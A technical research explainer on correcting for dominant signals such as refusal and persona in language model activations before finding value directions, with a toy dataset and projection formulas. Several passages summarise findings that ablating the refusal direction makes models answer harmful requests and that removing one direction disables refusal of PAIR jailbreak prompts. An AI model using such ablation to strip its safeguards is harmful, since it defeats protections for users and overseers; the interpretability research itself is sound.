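# Removing dominant nuisance signals from language model activations before looking for value-related features

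## Activations, directions and the problem of a dominant signal

A language model's activations are long lists of numbers, which researchers search for traces of the values, preferences and character traits that show in the model's answers. These traces are often weak, and the activations also contain much larger patterns, such as the one that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. A large pattern can hide a small one or be mixed with it. Removing a dominant nuisance signal means estimating the large pattern and taking it out, or allowing for it in the analysis, before looking for the small one. Biologists met the same problem in genomics about two decades ago, when they noticed that the day a laboratory processed a sample often affected the measurements more than the disease under study. They have since built and criticised many corrections, and their experience is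 a useful guide to how such corrections fail.

Here, the *target* is the value-related feature a researcher wants to find. The *nuisance* is any other variation that hides the target or correlates with it.

### How texts become directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it produces an *activation*, a vector of usually a few thousand numbers. Researchers mostly take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A *direction* is a vector of length one, in the same space as the activations, that a researcher takes to represent a concept or behaviour. Researchers score an activation along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

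Most of the methods in this area rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has a good deal of experimental support.

The commonest way to find a direction is the *difference in means*. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, began with 26,334 queries from real conversations and let a model answer them. For each value they studied, a second model sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each answer, then over all answers in each set, and subtracted:

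d = (mean activation, value expressed) − (mean activation, value not expressed)

Dividing d by its length gives a direction. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of texts share and leaves any average difference between them, whether or not it relates to the value.

Han and colleagues justify using the difference in means by showing that any linear direction that predicts a concept must point at least partly the same way. Among edits that add one fixed vector, moving along the difference in means also has the largest guaranteed effect on the concept. But the result takes the texts and labels as given, so the difference in means can also reflect anything else that correlates with the label. The choice of tokens used to compute the vector matters too. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector from all tokens raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by 2.43, while adding one from only the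 middle five tokens of each answer raised them by 0.13.

*Principal components* can be found without labels. One subtracts the overall mean from a set of activations and finds the direction of greatest variance, which is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A component's explained variance is its share of the total variance. Because components are ranked only by variance, a value that accounts for half a percent of the total will rank low or be spread across several components. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates value directions in three ways: by principal components, by averaging and by training a classifier. The principal component method can work only if the value is the largest source of variation in the examples.

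### Reading a feature and changing behaviour

A *probe* is a simple classifier or score that reads a concept from activations without changing the model. *Steering* changes the activations h to h + λv while the model runs, where v is a direction and λ sets the strength, and the researcher checks whether the output changes. *Ablation* removes the direction during the run by changing h to h − (h·v)v, which has a score of zero along v.

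A direction may work well for one of these uses and poorly for another. Han and colleagues trained probes that recognised value expression with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of about 0.95 out of 1. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the probes' weights moved the questionnaire score by 1.72, while steering with the difference in means moved it by 2.41. On Llama-3.1-8B the shifts were 0.88 and 1.45. A probe can separate the two sets using a combination of activations that the model itself does not use.

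The best layer for reading a feature can also differ from the best layer for steering with it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, had it choose which to complete, and fitted a probe to the resulting ratings. The probe's scores correlated at about 0.87 with the model's ratings of tasks outside the training set. When they added the probe's direction to the first task's tokens and subtracted it from the second's, the chance that the model picked the first task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative strength to about 0.99 at the most positive. Reading generalised best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23.

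Successfully steering a model with a direction does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of a feature. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction from a principal component analysis reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, but ablating it did not completely erase the language's identity, presumably because the models also represent language elsewhere. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a readable variable may have no causal connection to the output, and recommends using reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

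### What counts as a value-related feature

Many studies take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz defines them as motivational goals and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, far apart. Zheng and colleagues add 21 more, including justice, honour and long-term orientation.

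Directions for neighbouring values on the circle should be similar, which provides a check from outside the model. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry*, using a finer version of the circle with 20 values. They first subtracted the average of all 20 directions, because a component common to every value would make the directions look alike. In the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B, the best method's directions matched the circle with a rank correlation of 0.51. In the instruction-tuned version, which had further training to behave as an assistant, the correlation was 0.33. Refusal training may have contributed to the drop, but instruction tuning changes much else, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Abootorabi and colleagues also caution that real arguments often express several values at once, so each direction is an aggregate.

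Preferences are the other common target. A *stated preference* is what a model reports when asked. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 every possible pair from a list of 64 activities, asked it to choose one from each pair, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

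A *revealed preference* is one that a model shows through its choices, but researchers disagree about which choices count. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, count decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a decision about a hypothetical trolley problem has no consequences for the model, and they required 20 models to carry out whichever task they picked. The stricter definition seems right, since a hypothetical choice is still a kind of self-report. Researchers can look for a direction for either kind of preference, but a direction found for one may not work for the other.

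Gilg and colleagues also distinguish descriptive representations, such as a model's representation of ice cream as cold, from evaluative ones, such as its representation of ice cream as good. The distinction applies to values too. A direction that activates on any text about locks and passwords describes a topic, whereas a feature for the value of security should track how much weight security gets.

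### Masking and confounding

A strong nuisance causes two different problems, and discussions of "dominant signals" often run them together.

In *masking*, the nuisance adds a large amount of variance unrelated to the target but doesn't change the size of the target itself. Estimates become imprecise and weak effects go unnoticed, but the estimates are still right on average and improve with more data.

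*Confounding* occurs when the nuisance correlates with the target and becomes part of the estimate, so more data brings the estimate closer to the wrong answer. A dataset has a *confounded design* if the target and nuisance occur together so often that no analysis can fully separate them.

Biologists draw the same distinction for *batch effects*, the variation that comes from how or when a laboratory processed its samples. Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, write that at their mildest these effects cost statistical power, and at their worst they are confounds that make a dataset useless. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, tie the difference to the design. They model each measurement as

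Y = α + β(group) + γ(batch) + ε

where α is a baseline, β the effect of the group under study, γ the effect of the batch and ε random error. If every batch contains the groups in the same proportions, γ only adds spread. If the proportions differ, part of γ shows up as a difference between groups that does not exist.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, found that topic was confounded with the value of security in their data. They had asked GPT-4o for texts that express the value and texts that do not. The positive texts were full of words like "digital" and "financial", which hardly appeared in the negative ones. Of the 25 most frequent words on each side, 22 were absent from the other side's list. A classifier trained on such data learns the topic along with the value. They then had GPT-4o rewrite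 each positive text to change only the value and keep the setting the same. The number of words absent from the other list fell from 22 to eight, mostly words like "safe" and "secure" that relate to the value itself.

Preferences are harder to disentangle in this way. The activities at the bottom of Sofroniew and colleagues' scale are the sort of thing models refuse to do, and Wang and colleagues found that a high risk of harm lowered a question's rating. A difference in means between liked and disliked tasks will therefore partly reflect refusal. Gilg and colleagues also found that steering along their preference direction overrode refusals of harmful requests. This overlap could be contamination, or simply part of what it is for a model to disprefer something. Arithmetic on the activations can't settle which, because the answer depends on how we define the target.

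### Prompts by dimensions, samples by genes

Statistical methods from genomics are easy to apply to language models because the data have the same shape. An interpretability dataset is a table with one row per prompt and one column per activation dimension. A gene expression dataset has one row per sample or cell and one column per gene. *Current best practices in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) reports that human single-cell datasets can have up to 25,000 genes. Prompts are labelled by value and refusal, and samples or cells by disease and batch. In Nygaard and colleagues' equation, "value expressed" can replace group and "refused" can replace batch without changing the algebra.

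Refusal is harder to treat as a nuisance signal than a batch effect is, because the model learned it and later layers use it to produce the answer. A batch effect is an artefact of reagents, chips and equipment. A perfect laboratory would have none, and a biologist loses nothing by removing it.

The cell cycle, the sequence of stages a dividing cell passes through, is a closer analogy for refusal. It is a large source of variation in gene expression, and Luecken and Theis treat biological covariates like this separately from technical ones like batch. They warn that processes within an organism depend on each other, so correcting for one may mask the signal of another. Similarly, if a model expresses benevolence partly by refusing to help with cruelty, removing the refusal signal could also remove some of the benevolence signal.

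Each column of the gene table is a known gene, and a biologist can often name some that the disease should not affect. Columns of activations have no such descriptions. However, new data is easier to produce for a language model. Nygaard and colleagues recommend a balanced design from the start as the best protection, and a researcher can write new prompts in an afternoon, where a biologist would need new patients. The researcher still can't fully control the balance, because the model's behaviour determines which prompts end in refusal.

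### A toy dataset

A small artificial example makes the two problems exact, and later sections apply each correction to it. Activations have two dimensions and no noise. Refusal R, which is either 0 or 1, adds 10 along r = (1, 0). The value V, also 0 or 1, adds 1 along v = (0.6, 0.8). So each activation is

x = 10·R·r + V·v

The two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.6 (the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). V is present in half the prompts. R occurs in 70% of the prompts with V and in 30% of those without it.

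| Prompt | Share of prompts | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither V nor R | 35% | (0, 0) |
| V only | 15% | (0.6, 0.8) |
| R only | 15% | (10, 0) |
| V and R | 35% | (10.6, 0.8) |

The variance is 26.29 along the first axis and 0.16 along the second, so the first axis accounts for about 99% of the total. The first principal component is two degrees from r. A plot of these data would show two clumps, refused and answered, and a viewer would need to look closely to see that each clump is two points.

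Now take the difference in means for V. Prompts with the value average (7.6, 0.8): refusal contributes 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the first coordinate and the value itself contributes the rest. Prompts without it average (3, 0). The difference is

d = (4.6, 0.8) = v + 10·(0.7 − 0.3)·r

The vector d contains the full true effect of the value, v, plus four units of the refusal direction, r. Its cosine similarity is 0.73 with v and 0.99 with r. A researcher who labelled d "the value direction" would have a vector that is close to the refusal direction.

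If R instead occurred in half the prompts of both groups, the bracket would be zero and d would equal v. Refusal would then only add sampling noise to the estimate of v. In a random sample of 100 prompts with V and 100 without, the refusal rates would typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance, giving an error of about 0.7 along r, compared with a true length of 1 for v. With 10,000 prompts in each group, the error would shrink to about 0.07. In the confounded version, the error of four units along r remains however many prompts one collects. Explained variance does not distinguish the two cases, because the first principal component accounts for 99.5% of the variance in the confounded data and 99.4% in the balanced data.

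Respectable accuracy doesn't rule out confounding either. Suppose we project the confounded prompts onto d and set the threshold halfway between the two group means. The threshold falls between the clumps and separates the prompts purely by refusal, yet it labels V correctly 70% of the time. The second coordinate, which does not depend on R, would label every prompt correctly.

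## Which signals dominate activations, and how to tell

Refusal accounts for about 99% of the variance in the toy dataset, but it can account for far less in real models. Researchers call refusal dominant because a single direction often controls whether a model refuses, but activations may vary very little along that direction. The signal's apparent size depends on the model, layer, token position and prompts.

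### The standard refusal direction

The usual method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activations at a token just after the instruction, and took the difference between the two mean activations. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made them answer harmful ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), which treats persona as a cause of refusal, uses the same method with 450 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and 450 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

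Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the direction from layer 11, one of two layers where it best separated refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones. Ablating it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left the rate on benign requests at zero.

### Strong control with little variance

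A direction *dominates in variance* if it accounts for a large share of the spread in a set of activations, and it *dominates behaviour* if adding or removing it changes what the model does. A direction that dominates behaviour can account for little of the variance, and so be missing from the top principal components.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct ranked in the lowest tenth by variance. Yet ablating it reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left a score for moral judgement almost unchanged (0.73 against 0.75). In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal signal was also in the lowest tenth at all four token positions that carried it. Directions for moral content and persona had ordinary to high variance. By this measure, the value-related signal is larger than the refusal signal, which is the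 opposite of the usual worry.

The low variance seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the same recipe to the base model, the resulting direction ranked at the 37th percentile, and its cosine similarity with the final refusal direction was only 0.155.

In other datasets, a signal other than refusal or morality dominates, such as the type of task. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis, with both harmless and sensitive content. They measured how tightly the activations clustered with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping the activations by task reached a score of 0.45 at layer 12, while grouping them by whether the model refused, within a task, never exceeded 0.17. The task clusters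 were tight partly because every translation prompt began with much the same words.

Some of this dependence on the prompts is simple arithmetic. If the model refuses a fraction p of the prompts, and refusal shifts activations by a distance g along r, refusal contributes

g² · p · (1 − p)

to the variance. In the toy dataset g is 10. Suppose that the value still occurs in half the prompts, independently of refusal, so that it contributes 0.25.

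| Prompts refused | Variance from refusal | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 99% |
| 10% | 9 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 80% |
| 0.25% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 29% |

The same signal can thus account for nearly all the variance or less than a third of it. In every row, ablation still removes the full 10 units from each refused prompt. Real activations also vary for many other reasons, so the signal's share of their variance will be lower.

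A direction's measured effect on behaviour also depends on the prompts. If a model refuses none of the prompts in a dataset, ablating the refusal direction can't lower the refusal rate, but adding the direction might still make the model refuse all of them.

### The shift that safety training causes

Refusal does come first in variance when one looks at how safety training changes activations. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. The harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. At each layer, they compared activations before and after training and fitted the linear map that best turned one into the other:

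x_after ≈ W·x_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. The change, W − I, was split by singular value decomposition into orthogonal directions, each with a size σ. A direction's share of the change is its σ² divided by the sum of all the σ².

The leading direction accounted for most of the shift. With supervised training, that direction alone reached every variance threshold tested in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the number kept rising until the last layer.

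Ablating the leading direction at layer 25 removed the trained model's ability to refuse. Smaller directions had narrower roles. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional". Another responded when a prompt combined "imagine" with the phrase "Sure, I'm happy to help", a pattern typical of the PAIR jailbreak method. Removing that direction made the model stop refusing PAIR prompts, but it still refused other attacks.

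The model already refused many harmful requests before the experiment, so these shares describe only an additional round of training. In the supervised version, the model learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe, so the leading direction may represent a judgement of harm as much as a decision to refuse.

Pan and colleagues also tried to predict refusal from components of the activations themselves instead of the shift, and even the best component failed. Refusal was the main thing the training changed, but not one of the main ways activations differed from one another. A researcher who removes the top few principal components to remove refusal may therefore remove something else.

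### How many dimensions refusal has

Researchers still disagree about whether one direction is enough to represent refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

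For refusals of harmful requests, one direction did nearly as well as five, and different estimation methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. For refusal in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request, even five directions were not enough. Ablating them had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's text incoherent.

The two results come from different kinds of data, which weakens the comparison. For harmful requests, Wang and colleagues contrasted harmful and harmless prompts and read the activations at the end of the prompt. For general refusal, they contrasted refusing and agreeing answers to the same harmless question and read the activations at the end of the answer. Because the model has already refused by then, the general refusal directions may reflect the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. A better comparison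 would use the same harmless prompts with and without an instruction to refuse, and read both before the answer begins.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, used the same method to compute a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including help with crime, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but steering with any of them had almost the same effect. At the reported strength, the model refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of benign ones. Differences between directions would be hard to detect when the model refuses almost everything, although the curves at lower strengths were also similar.

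In Gemma, ablating any single-category direction turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, while ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven categories turned 81.1%. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 39.1% for the best single-category direction and 69.5% for the mixture direction.

Steering with a direction can work even when ablating it leaves most of the signal in place. Suppose that a model's refusals depend on a direction w, and a researcher finds a direction u whose cosine with w is 0.5. Adding λu raises the score along w by 0.5λ, so doubling the steering strength makes up for the poor match. Ablating u from an activation that lies along w leaves 75% of its score along w, and there is no strength setting to increase. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures all of refusal. Researchers who want to remove refusal from a dataset need evidence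 from ablation on the kinds of refusal the dataset contains.

### What else the direction may contain

The standard method sorts prompts by harmfulness. Models refuse most of the harmful ones, so the resulting direction mixes recognizing harm with deciding to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed separating harmfulness from refusal by token position. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *HARC*, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to estimate a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at a token that the chat format adds after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions was highest around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28. Maskey and colleagues took their refusal direction from a layer next to layer 12. At that depth, removing "refusal" will probably also remove much of the model's recognition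 of harm. Because both estimates use the same labels, the separation depends entirely on the choice of token.

Maskey and colleagues held harmfulness constant by using only benign prompts. They subtracted the mean activation for prompts the model answered from the mean for prompts it wrongly refused. At layer 17, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the standard refusal direction. Either much of the standard direction is related to harm, or mistaken refusals work differently from justified ones. Maskey and colleagues favour the second explanation because the direction for mistaken refusals varied between tasks, but the data seem compatible with both.

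Whether refusal uses the same information as moral judgement matters for value research. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by copying parts of the activations between matched requests and measuring how much of the refusal response carried over. In OLMo-3, copying a single harm direction affected refusal as much as copying a wider set of moral directions, while the effect on moral judgement increased as the set grew. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. In Llama, by contrast, refusal relied on broad moral content. Removing refusal may therefore remove more moral information from Llama than from OLMo.

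The direction can also reflect where the prompts came from. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe that distinguished justified from mistaken refusals almost perfectly from the first layer on, before the model could have done much processing. They suspect the probe relied on surface differences between the two groups of prompts, which came from different datasets.

Grammar may also be a dominant signal. Many harmful test prompts are commands, such as "Write a guide for hacking into a government database." If the harmless prompts include more questions or statements, the difference in means will partly reflect that difference in grammar. This problem is even worse for directions computed from pairs of refusing and agreeing phrases, because the phrases differ in grammar as well as in stance. To check for it, one can compare the commands "Explain how to forge a passport" and "Explain how to renew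 a passport" with a statement about each activity. If the score along the direction changes more between commands and statements than between forging and renewing, the direction mostly represents grammar.

Refusals also have their own register, in which a model may apologise, warn of danger or point out that it is only a language model. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and neutral prompts in Gemma-2-9B. They added this direction while the model answered questions about itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which it already refused without it. Adding the direction raised the rate of safety words and phrases such as "dangerous" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. Gemma still refused more than 80% of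 the time. Adding a direction for questions about the model to harmful prompts had a much weaker effect.

Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the standard direction is a mixture of components for different categories of refusal. Their geometric evidence is weak. They fitted each component to ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where a classifier can perfectly separate almost any labelling. Their classifier direction for harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means on the same kind of data, and the estimation method alone could cause a gap of that size. The steering result is stronger because it has random controls and reappeared in a smaller Gemma model.

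This experiment shows that the direction affects how a model refuses. If the direction tracked only the grammar of prompts, it would be unlikely to have this effect, and ablating it would be unlikely to stop refusals. The experiment doesn't settle the question about grammar, because that question concerns the prompts rather than the wording of the answers. Grammar may contaminate a particular estimate, but it is a poor explanation of the refusal direction as a whole.

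### The Assistant Axis

A model's persona, the character in which it answers, can be another dominant signal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as editors and ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five sets of instructions. The researchers discarded out-of-character answers, averaged the activations for each character, and computed the principal components of these averages.

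In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to characters close to an ordinary AI assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. The characters' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. The model's default persona was only 3% of the range from the assistant end, whereas on each of the next nine components it was at least 27% from either end.

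It took four components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Because components are ordered from largest to smallest, the first must account for at least 17.5% of the variance in Gemma, but could account for as little as about 4% in Llama. A component can have the same meaning in two models but explain very different shares of their variance.

The Assistant Axis is a difference in means, the average activation in the default persona minus the average over the other characters. At the middle layer of each model, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference in means for other models, because the first component may be something else. Similarly, the first component of a set of concept vectors may not be refusal, and a later section describes one that was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction.

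Here too, the prompts help determine which signal dominates. Using 275 characters ensures that persona varies, and averaging over many answers cancels most of the variation in topic and wording. In 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of persona space together explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, and the Assistant Axis is only one part of that space. The axis also strongly affects behaviour. Steering the models away from its assistant end made them more willing to take on other characters fully.

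Treating this axis as a nuisance is harder to justify than treating refusal as one, because it may capture traits that someone studying character wants to find. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of characters, the first component ran from traits such as conscientious and calm to ones such as flippant and bitter.

### Checks to run first

It is worth measuring a suspected nuisance before removing it, on the same prompts, layer and token position as the value analysis itself. The simplest measure is the share of variance along a unit direction u:

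share(u) = uᵀΣu / trace(Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and its trace is the total variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the average direction has a share of 0.024%. The useful comparison is with the share of the estimated target direction. If refusal has the smaller share, it is unlikely to be masking the target.

Refusal can still confound the target. Suppose that in the toy dataset the model refused 10% of prompts with the value and none of those without it. Refusal would then add a component of length one along r to the difference in means, the same length as the true value vector. The refusal rate in each group therefore needs to be reported alongside the variance.

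The next check is the cosine between the nuisance and the target. Two random directions in a space this large have a cosine close to zero, about 0.012 in OLMo-3. But activations often vary along only a few directions, and then unrelated directions can look similar. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

(sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

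where the variances are those of the principal components. At the token just before the answer, the ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3 and 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. At tokens inside the prompt, it was above 40 and above 33.

At the token before the answer, the cosine between the refusal and moral-judgement directions was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, random directions with the same covariance as the activations reached 0.42 at the 95th percentile, so 0.32 is no evidence of overlap. The comparison can also miss overlap that exists. At the same token in OLMo-3, moral directions that should have been similar to one another scored below chance, so a low score there could not show that moral content was absent.

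A high cosine between two directions also can't show, on its own, how much of the overlap is real and how much comes from the choice of prompts. In the confounded toy dataset, the estimated value direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the refusal direction, but the true value direction has a cosine of 0.6.

Stability is the third thing to check. Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split 400 refused and 400 answered prompts into halves and found a reliability of 0.99 for the refusal direction. This shows that the estimate is precise, but not that the direction represents only refusal, because both halves share the full set's confounds. A more demanding test uses prompts from another source, with different topics and reasons for refusing. Joad and colleagues found cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for their categories, which suggests how much a direction can change.

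Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, give a good example of such a test. They estimated the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Two independent estimates in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969. Between English and the other languages, the similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

Noise explains little of the Swahili result. Two independent Swahili estimates had a cosine of 0.886, and correcting for the noise in both languages gives

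0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Poor translation might explain more, since another language model translated the prompts and no human checked them. Either way, an axis estimated in English would remove only part of the persona signal from Swahili data.

The same comparison should be made across layers. Harmfulness and refusal separate in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the number of directions changed by safety training also varies with depth. The layer where ablation works best may be one where refusal is still mixed with harmfulness. If the candidate value direction overlaps with refusal at layer 12 but not at layer 25, the later layer is the better place to look for the value.

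## Projecting out a direction

The simplest correction subtracts from each activation whatever lies along the nuisance direction. For an activation h and a unit vector r,

h′ = h − (h·r)r

Multiplying r by the score h·r gives the part of h that lies along r. Subtracting that part from h leaves a vector at right angles to r. This operation is an orthogonal projection.

In the toy dataset, a refused prompt that expresses the value has the activation (10.6, 0.8), and r is (1, 0). The score is 10.6, so projecting out r subtracts (10.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8). A second projection changes nothing because the score is now zero.

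The formula works only if r has length 1. A raw difference in means usually has some other length. If its length is 2, using it without rescaling subtracts four times the correct amount.

### Several directions at once

Removing refusal may require projecting out several directions, and a researcher may want to remove persona or topic as well. Projecting out each direction in turn works only if they are all at right angles to one another, because otherwise removing one direction can reintroduce a component along another. Suppose the two directions are r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0, 1). Its score along r₁ is zero, so the first projection doesn't change it. The second subtracts 0.8·r₂ and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which has a score of −0.48 along r₁.

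The remedy is to replace the directions with an orthonormal basis, a set of unit vectors at right angles to one another that spans the same space. One keeps the first direction, removes from the second its part along the first, rescales what is left to length one, and continues down the list. With basis vectors q₁ to qₖ, the projection is

h′ = h − (h·q₁)q₁ − … − (h·qₖ)qₖ

In the example, the basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1). Projecting out both directions leaves nothing of the activation, which is correct because they span the whole plane.

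### Projecting the data or the finished vector

A researcher can project the nuisance direction out of every activation and then estimate the target direction, or estimate the target direction from the original activations and then project the nuisance direction out of it. For a difference in means, both methods give the same vector, because the average of the projected activations equals the projection of their average. Scoring an original activation with the projected vector also gives the same number as scoring the projected activation with the original vector.

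Projecting r out of the finished probe and projecting it out of the training data give different results when the estimate involves more than averaging. Suppose the target appears only in the second of three coordinates, while the same noise appears in all three. A probe would typically cancel the noise by subtracting half of the first coordinate and half of the third from the second. If r is the first coordinate, projecting it out of this probe leaves half of the noise. A probe trained on projected data would instead subtract the whole third coordinate, which cancels all of the noise.

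Principal components also depend on whether we compute them before or after projecting out r. If refusal dominates the data, the first component is almost r, and projecting r out of it leaves a short remnant that may be mostly noise. Projecting r out of the data first makes the first component the direction of largest remaining variation. It is therefore better to project before estimating either probes or principal components.

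Adding a steering vector with the refusal direction projected out leaves the model's own refusal signal in place. Projecting that direction out of the activations as the model runs, which is called ablation, removes this signal too.

### What projection costs

Suppose that the true target is a unit vector t whose cosine with r is c. Projection leaves

t′ = t − c·r

and the squared length of t′ is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c². The target has lost the share c² of its squared length. The cosine between t′ and t is (1 − c²)/√(1 − c²), or √(1 − c²), which is also the length that remains.

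| Cosine of target and nuisance | Squared length lost | Length left, and cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.44 |

Projecting out a direction that overlaps only slightly with t removes little of t, but the loss rises steeply once the overlap exceeds about 0.5. Rescaling t′ to length one restores its length but does not change its cosine with t.

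*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proves the same result for several directions. If the directions together account for a share ε of a vector's squared length, removing them leaves a vector with √(1 − ε) of the original length and a cosine of √(1 − ε) with the original. ε is the sum of the shares along an orthonormal basis for the removed directions. For example, a target with a cosine of 0.5 to each of three orthogonal directions loses 25% of its squared length if one is removed and 75% if all three are.

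By comparison, removing 12 random directions from a space of 4,096 dimensions takes away only about 0.3% of a vector's squared length on average. Removing a random direction nearly always leaves a vector almost unchanged, so using one as a control shows only that the projection procedure is harmless. A stricter control would remove an irrelevant direction that has the same cosine with the vector as the nuisance direction does.

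Projecting out r removes the part of the target direction that lies along r. This removes contamination if the overlap comes from a confounded set of prompts, but it removes some of the target itself if the model represents the target partly along r. An oblique projection, which removes r along a slanted line instead of a perpendicular one, can preserve the target but requires more information about the data.

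### The toy dataset after projection

The difference in means for the value was d = (4.6, 0.8), the sum of the true value vector v = (0.6, 0.8) and four unwanted units of r. Projecting out the true r removes all four unwanted units, but also the 0.6 of v that lay along r, leaving (0, 0.8). The cosine of this result with v is 0.80, matching the formula for an overlap of 0.6.

The projection raises this cosine only slightly, from 0.73, but it improves detection of the value much more. Every prompt with the value now scores 0.8 and every other prompt scores zero, so the cleaned direction labels all of them correctly, compared with 70% for d. It also detects the value better than the true v does. The four kinds of prompt score 0, 1, 6 and 7 along v, and any single threshold mislabels at least 15% of the prompts because refusal still affects the score.

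Steering with the cleaned direction is slightly weaker. If later layers read the value along v, a step of length one along the cleaned direction raises their score by 0.8 instead of 1. Increasing the steering strength by 25% makes up the difference.

A researcher doesn't know the true r, however, and has to estimate it. In these data, 70% of refused prompts express the value, against 30% of answered ones. The average refused prompt is (10.42, 0.56) and the average answered prompt is (0.18, 0.24), so the estimated refusal direction is proportional to

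(10.24, 0.32) = 10·r + (0.7 − 0.3)·v

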